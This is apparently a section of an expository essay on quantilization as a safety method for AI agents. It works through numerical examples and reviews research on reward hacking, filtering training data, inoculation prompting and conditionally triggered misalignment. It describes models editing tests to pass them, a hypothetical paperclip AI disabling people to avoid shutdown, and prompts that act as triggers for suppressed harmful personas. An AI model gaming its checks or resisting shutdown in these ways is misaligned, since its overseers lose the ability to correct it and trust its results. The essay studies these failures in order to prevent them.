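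If the 1/q limit has to hold for every possible harm, Jermyn's puzzlement seems justified, because the optimality theorem already identifies the best rule under that condition. The agent can do better if the limit covers only harms in the named domain. Suppose the designers of the trading agent limit only the damage to other people's savings, and that plan A, the panic, is the only plan that damages them. At q = 0.25 the agent may still start a panic up to 4% of the time, but it can follow plan B the other 96% of the time, which raises its expected profit from $29,600 to $42,000.

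However, plan B is to borrow heavily, and the agent now does so 24 times as often as traders do. If heavy borrowing does some other kind of harm, for example to the lenders, the limit of 4 no longer applies to that harm. The extra profit depends on knowing in advance which harms matter, and the ordinary guarantee is attractive mainly because it doesn't require that knowledge.

Taylor also discusses "butterfly effects", the large and remote consequences of small acts. A trader who leaves for lunch a minute late may set off a chain of accidents that changes who wins an election decades later. If an agent could foresee such chains, ordinary actions would have the extreme expected utilities that quantilizers handle badly.

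One problem is that the human level of harm becomes enormous. Suppose that every ordinary act eventually does either 1,000 units of good or 1,000 units of harm, with equal probability. People's average net effect is zero, but their average harm, ignoring the good, is 500. At q = 0.1, the limit on the agent's expected harm is 5,000, which is more than the 1,000 units any act can do.

Remote consequences can also dominate the ranking. If the score includes them and they vary ten times as much as performance on the task, selecting the top tenth improves performance by only 0.17 standard deviations, instead of 1.75. Nearly all of the selection then favours ordinary-looking acts for their effects on the distant future.

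Designers can leave remote consequences out of the score, for instance by counting only this month's profit. If those consequences are unrelated to profit, selecting for profit keeps their average the same as when people act. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it allows for the worst case, in which the highest-scoring actions also have the most harmful hidden effects. That seems far-fetched for an agent with a small trading account. It seems less far-fetched for an agent that manages a large part of an economy, where very high profits are likely to come with large effects on everyone else.

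### Modest goals can still conflict with ours

Keeping q mild doesn't help if the goal sets the agent against people. In a forum discussion of AIs with limited goals, one participant imagined an AI whose goal is only a few trillion paperclips. If people would switch it off on learning of this goal, its surest plan may be to remove their ability to interfere. The participant thought researchers had recognised quantilization as a dead end for essentially this reason.

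This is a strong objection to an agent that searches all possible plans for the most certain one, but a weaker objection to a quantilizer that selects from human behaviour. At about a gram each, a few trillion paperclips would take a few million tonnes of steel, well under 1% of what the world makes in a year. Most people filling such an order would hire factories, and hardly any would attack anyone, so c would be far below s. But people achieve some goals only by coercing others. For those goals, c is about as large as s, and no value of q is both useful and safe.

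Even a slight advantage over people can have large effects. In the discussion of recursive quantilizers, Demski pointed out that society rewards its top performers out of all proportion to how much better they are. An AI that wrote slightly better than any human author could earn a fortune and gain hugely disproportionate influence. Even if each of its acts were common among people, it might end up with more power than any of the people it learned from.

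In reply to the paperclip objection, one researcher working on limited goals argued that such conflicts are ultimately between people, because people give AIs their tasks. On this view, an AI should refuse a task that would interfere with other people's foreseeable goals. When it accepts a task, a modest goal leaves it a choice of plans, and it should choose by explicit safety tests, such as how much power a plan would give it, rather than at random. The researcher worried that unsafe ways of reaching a goal may not be rare enough for a random choice to avoid them.

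## Whether the human distribution can be cleaned

If unsafe behaviour is too common among the top scorers, designers can try to make it rarer before the quantilizer draws an action. They can leave cheating out of the demonstrations, avoid the range of scores where cheating is common, or change the score so that cheating no longer raises it. If the human distribution is a learned model, they can also change what the model learns from bad examples.

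Most of these repairs need some way to recognise cheating. If designers had a perfect detector, they could forbid everything it flagged and let a maximiser choose from the rest, so they wouldn't need a quantilizer to prevent cheating. A repair is therefore most valuable if it works with a detector too unreliable to stop a maximiser from cheating.

### Choosing the demonstrators

In the earlier example, one person in 100 cheats, and cheating adds three points to a normally distributed score. Suppose a background check removes nine cheats in ten and no honest people. Cheats are then 0.1% of the population, and their share of the top 1% falls from 63% to 7.4%. The quantilizer also becomes more useful, because able honest people replace the cheats who were removed. If cheating has no effect on real performance, that performance rises from 1.49 to 2.52 at q = 0.01.

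The same check would barely help a maximiser. In a population of a million it misses 1,000 cheats, and the highest remaining score almost certainly belongs to one of them. A small enough q can undo the benefit for a quantilizer too. At q = 0.001, cheats still make up 40% of those it copies. Real checks may also miss more than one cheat in ten. Jacob and Levitt's method caught less than 60% of the altered answers they planted, and a check that removed 60% of cheats would leave cheats making up 29% of the top hundredth.

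A check can only remove people for things they have done. In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 traders would start a panic if they could, but only one of them has the money. A check of trading records removes that one and leaves the other nine, so the remaining records contain no panics. But about 0.9% of the remaining 999 traders would start a panic if they had a billion dollars. For an agent with that much money and q = 0.1, the limit on the chance of a panic is therefore 9%, rather than the zero estimated from the records.

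People who know about the check also have a reason to behave until it is over. Demski and Garrabrant make this point about adversaries in general, who won't want to start manipulating a measure until testing has finished. Staged temptations would expose some of the people being checked, but it is hard to stage the temptation of overwhelming power convincingly.

Designers could instead rely on a few people they know well, but the demonstrations would cover a narrower range and provide less evidence of safety. If ten honest people give one demonstration each, the best of the ten scores 1.5 on average, compared with 2.7 for the top 1% of all honest people. More attempts from each person would widen the range, but ten people making 100 attempts a day each would take eight years to reach the three million catastrophe-free attempts needed to confirm a catastrophe rate below one in a million. If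 one of the ten is a skilled cheat, 10% of the distribution is bad, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could copy that person every time.

### Skipping the top scorers

A trimmed quantilizer leaves out the top of the distribution, where cheats are most concentrated. In the same example, the top tenth of the population contains 95% of all cheats and the top hundredth contains 63%. The band between them is 9% of the population and contains 32% of the cheats, which equals 0.32% of the population. Cheats therefore make up 3.6% of the band, compared with 9.5% of the whole top tenth.

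| People the quantilizer copies | Cheats' share | Real performance if cheating is useless | Real performance if cheating also costs others 5 | Largest multiple of any act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 9.5% | 1.64 | 1.16 | 10 |
| Top 10%, leaving out the top 1% | 3.6% | 1.65 | 1.47 | 11.1 |
| Top 10%, after removing nine cheats in ten | 1.0% | 1.74 | 1.70 | 10 |
| Top 1% | 63% | 1.49 | −1.65 | 100 |
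| Top 1%, after removing nine cheats in ten | 7.4% | 2.52 | 2.15 | 100 |

Trimming costs nothing in real performance here, because the top hundredth was mostly fake. The worst-case multiple rises from 10 to 11.1 because the same total probability of 1 now covers 9% of the population instead of 10%. (In the filtered rows, the multiple is relative to the people who remain.)

Trimming doesn't require anyone to identify cheats, but how well it works depends on where they score. If cheating adds only one point, trimming lowers the cheats' share only from 3.8% to 3.3%. A cheat who controls the score can also aim for the band that trimming keeps. A teacher who changes answer sheets can decide how many answers to change, and some of Chicago's most suspicious classes had only ordinary gains. If every cheat aimed for the band, they would make up 11% of it, slightly more than the 10% they could reach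 without trimming. An ordinary quantilizer has the better guarantee for designers who have no idea where the harm lies. Trimming still doesn't help with a task that only the top 1% can do.

### Making cheating unprofitable

Subtracting the three points that cheating adds to a score would make cheats 1% of those selected at any q. Subtracting only two would still lower their share of the top hundredth from 63% to 8.7%.

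The designers can't correct for everything. Under Carey's framework, they can leave a required behaviour out of the score only if the demonstrations properly show it, so only rare human faults can go uncorrected. How rare depends on q. At q = 0.01, a fault that one person in 10,000 commits could appear in up to 1% of the agent's choices. If 1% is the most the designers will accept, the score has to penalise every fault that is more common than one in 10,000 and would otherwise score well. That is a long list, and it will include faults nobody has noticed yet. *When to use quantilization* also points out that the score must differ enough between actions to be worth following. If correcting it leaves most actions with nearly equal scores, imitation is the better choice.

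Designers who can't correct the score can still measure how wrong it is. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a 2023 forum post, Jeremy Gillen proposes choosing q from such a measurement. The agent has a probability distribution over what people might value, which it could learn from labelled examples of people doing tasks. Its designers check how well this distribution predicts the true value of ordinary human behaviour, which gives them an upper limit, B, on its average error. Gillen measures error as surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability density the agent gave the true value, shifted so that it is never negative. Taylor's proof still holds when surprise replaces harm, so the average surprise over the plans the agent selects is at most B/q. The agent considers every set of values consistent with this limit and chooses the mixture of plans that does best under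 the worst of them.

The result is often an ordinary quantilizer, and always is if the designers know the average gap between the score and the true value. If they know the average surprise instead, the best mixture sometimes leaves out the top of the distribution because the agent's estimates are too noisy there, which gives a principled reason for trimming.

The cheating example shows how an average gap can determine q. Cheats overstate their performance by three points and make up 1% of people, so the average gap is 0.03. Guaranteed performance is the average score minus 0.03/q, which peaks at 1.73 when q is about 0.05. Real performance there is 1.79, better than at q = 0.1 or q = 0.01. If each act of cheating also does five points of harm to others, the average gap is 0.08 and the best q rises to about 0.13.

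This is a much easier task for a detector. Designers would need only an average, not a verdict on every person or on each of the agent's plans, so they could investigate a random sample of people slowly and thoroughly. Their upper limit on that average has to be reasonably tight, however. Gillen cites a theoretical limit of about 16% on the error of a program that reads handwritten digits, whose true error was around 1.8%. In the cheating example, a limit ten times too high would raise the best q to about 0.4 and reduce guaranteed performance to 0.28. The average also applies only to the circumstances of the sample, so an audit of poor traders reveals little about rich ones.

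One commenter worried that developers would always be tempted to let an agent optimise slightly more than the calculation allowed. Gillen agreed, but hoped that a calculated q would be less tempting to adjust than an arbitrary one. Gillen now says that most of these writings from before mid-2023 don't represent Gillen's current views on how difficult alignment is.

Gillen's later post *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (2025) suggests describing a goal in several redundant ways and keeping some back as a check. An agent asked for coffee might plan only to get a hot cup onto the desk within five minutes. The designers then check that the plan involves no loud noises and doesn't change the number of people in the house. If the plan fails either check, something is wrong with the stated goal, and the agent should shut down. Chicago's retest worked in much the same way.

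Gillen acknowledges that a planner that knows about the check may look for ways around it, and that designers who keep revising the goal until a plan passes are in effect training on the check. A quantilizer is less exposed to the first problem because it doesn't invent plans to beat a check, although some of the people it copies may have done so. But checking after selection is less effective than removing cheats beforehand. If the check catches nine cheats in ten, the share of cheats at q = 0.01 falls from 63% to 14%, compared with 7.4% for the background check. The check also rejects more than half of the top hundredth, so the actual selection is stricter than q = 0.01.

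### Removing bad examples from training data

A developer who trains a model on human or machine demonstrations can delete the bad ones first. *Countdown-Code* shows how much this can matter. Its task is a number puzzle written as a program, which a model can pass by solving the puzzle or by editing the test. A stronger model wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the experimenters kept those that passed the test, as developers commonly do. About 1.2% of these were cheats. The experimenters trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on this set and then with reinforcement learning. It ended up cheating on over 96% of problems. When they deleted the cheats before training, cheating stayed near zero throughout and the model learned to solve about 78% of problems, the best result of any remedy they tried.

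Deleting the cheats required knowing whether each solution was correct, which is easy in arithmetic. A developer who could check every answer that easily while the system was running could score answers by correctness and wouldn't need a quantilizer to prevent this kind of cheating. But filtering requires checking a fixed set of examples only once, so the check can be slow or expensive. Clean examples also don't guarantee that a model won't cheat under strong optimisation. Two of the eight models in the experiment learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone.

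Filtering by outcome can miss a tendency that shows only in the reasoning. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, a 2025 forum post, the experimenters gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test, and told it to pass the tests even if that required special-casing. It complied 28% of the time. They kept only the honest solutions, checked many of them by hand, and trained the model on these without the instruction. It then cheated more often than before. Half of the honest solutions mentioned the tests in their reasoning and about a third stated an intention to pass them, so the model seems to have learned to think about cheating even though none of the examples contained any. But the same data made GPT-4.1, which already cheated a lot, cheat less. The experimenters also doubt that this effect explains cheating in leading models.

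Adding good examples is another option. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that removing text about AI from a model's early training data made the model better behaved, and that adding positive examples of AI conduct, about 1% of the data, worked far better. But the added examples are artificial, so the more they shape the distribution a quantilizer samples from, the less the ordinary record of human behaviour is evidence that the distribution is safe.

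Dilution can also hide bad behaviour instead of removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained models on mixtures of ordinary helpful answers and code with deliberate security flaws. Training on flawed code alone can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. With 20% flawed code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave bad answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When asked for the same answers in the form of a code template, it gave bad ones 22.3% of the time. A developer who tested only ordinary prompts would expect a quantilizer with q = 0.1 to give a bad answer at most 4% of the time. With the code template, the 1/q limit is over 200%, so it gives no guarantee.

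### Inoculation prompting

Developers can't always find the bad examples, or do without them. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the examples and changing the instructions. During training, developers add a request for the bad behaviour to every prompt, such as asking for code that passes the given test and fails on all other inputs. The model may then learn to cheat only when asked, so developers leave out the request at test time.

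In one experiment, every training example was a cheat. With two of the four inoculation prompts tested, the model still wrote more correct programs after training than before, presumably because the cheating examples also taught it to follow instructions and write proper code. The developer has to know what kind of cheating to expect, but doesn't need to detect which examples contain it, because the same prompt goes on good and bad examples alike. Adding the prompt to clean data did not significantly harm performance on the tasks, though in one case the model became worse at following instructions in general.

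The exact wording matters a great deal. In a test of whether models agree with users' mistakes, Wichers and colleagues found that telling the model to "behave" as if the user's answer was right worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way. Prompts that bring out the bad behaviour before training tend to work best, but they can be hard to find. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that many inoculation prompts failed to bring out the harmful behaviour, possibly because the original model refused. The method can also hurt performance. In *Countdown-Code*, it sharply reduced the number of puzzles the model solved early in training, and the model only partly recovered.

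Inoculation doesn't remove the behaviour. Tan and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that telling an inoculated model "You are evil" easily brought the behaviour back, and telling it that it writes insecure code did so to some extent. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless-looking prompts can also be triggers. They trained GPT-4.1 on examples that give it Hitler's persona, with an inoculation prompt asking it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When tested without that prompt, most of the inoculated models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler, compared with 31% of the time after training without inoculation. When tested with the prompt, they did so nearly every time, and some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

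Training a model on its own output seems to help. In another of their experiments, GPT-4.1 gave bad answers under the exact inoculation prompt 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. This is encouraging for developers such as Anthropic, which has used inoculation in the reinforcement learning of its production models, because a model probably learns from its own output in that training.

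*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming without Modifying the Specification* (2026) uses a related method. It collects answers to prompts that discourage cheating, then trains the model on those answers as if the prompts had allowed cheating. This is roughly the reverse of the experiment with perfect labels, and it has the opposite effect, making the model cheat less even though nobody has corrected the rewards.

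O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to confine bad behaviour more securely by inventing a word for the context where it is allowed. A new word means nothing to a model, so they first trained the model on documents explaining that AIs may misbehave in this context and nowhere else. They then trained it on harmful advice labelled with the word. Without the word in the prompt, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained without the preparatory documents. But ordinary inoculation prompting did better, and the benefit of the documents didn't reliably carry over to a smaller and a larger model. Prompts similar to the training data also still brought out more bad behaviour, even without the word.

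The safety of a quantilizer built on an inoculated model therefore depends on the prompt it runs under. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that a prompt brings back more of the suppressed behaviour when its effect on the model's internal activity is closer to that of the inoculation prompt, and that this similarity is a better predictor than the wording. Developers could use it to decide which prompts to test first, but they would still have to measure how often the model misbehaves under each one before choosing q.
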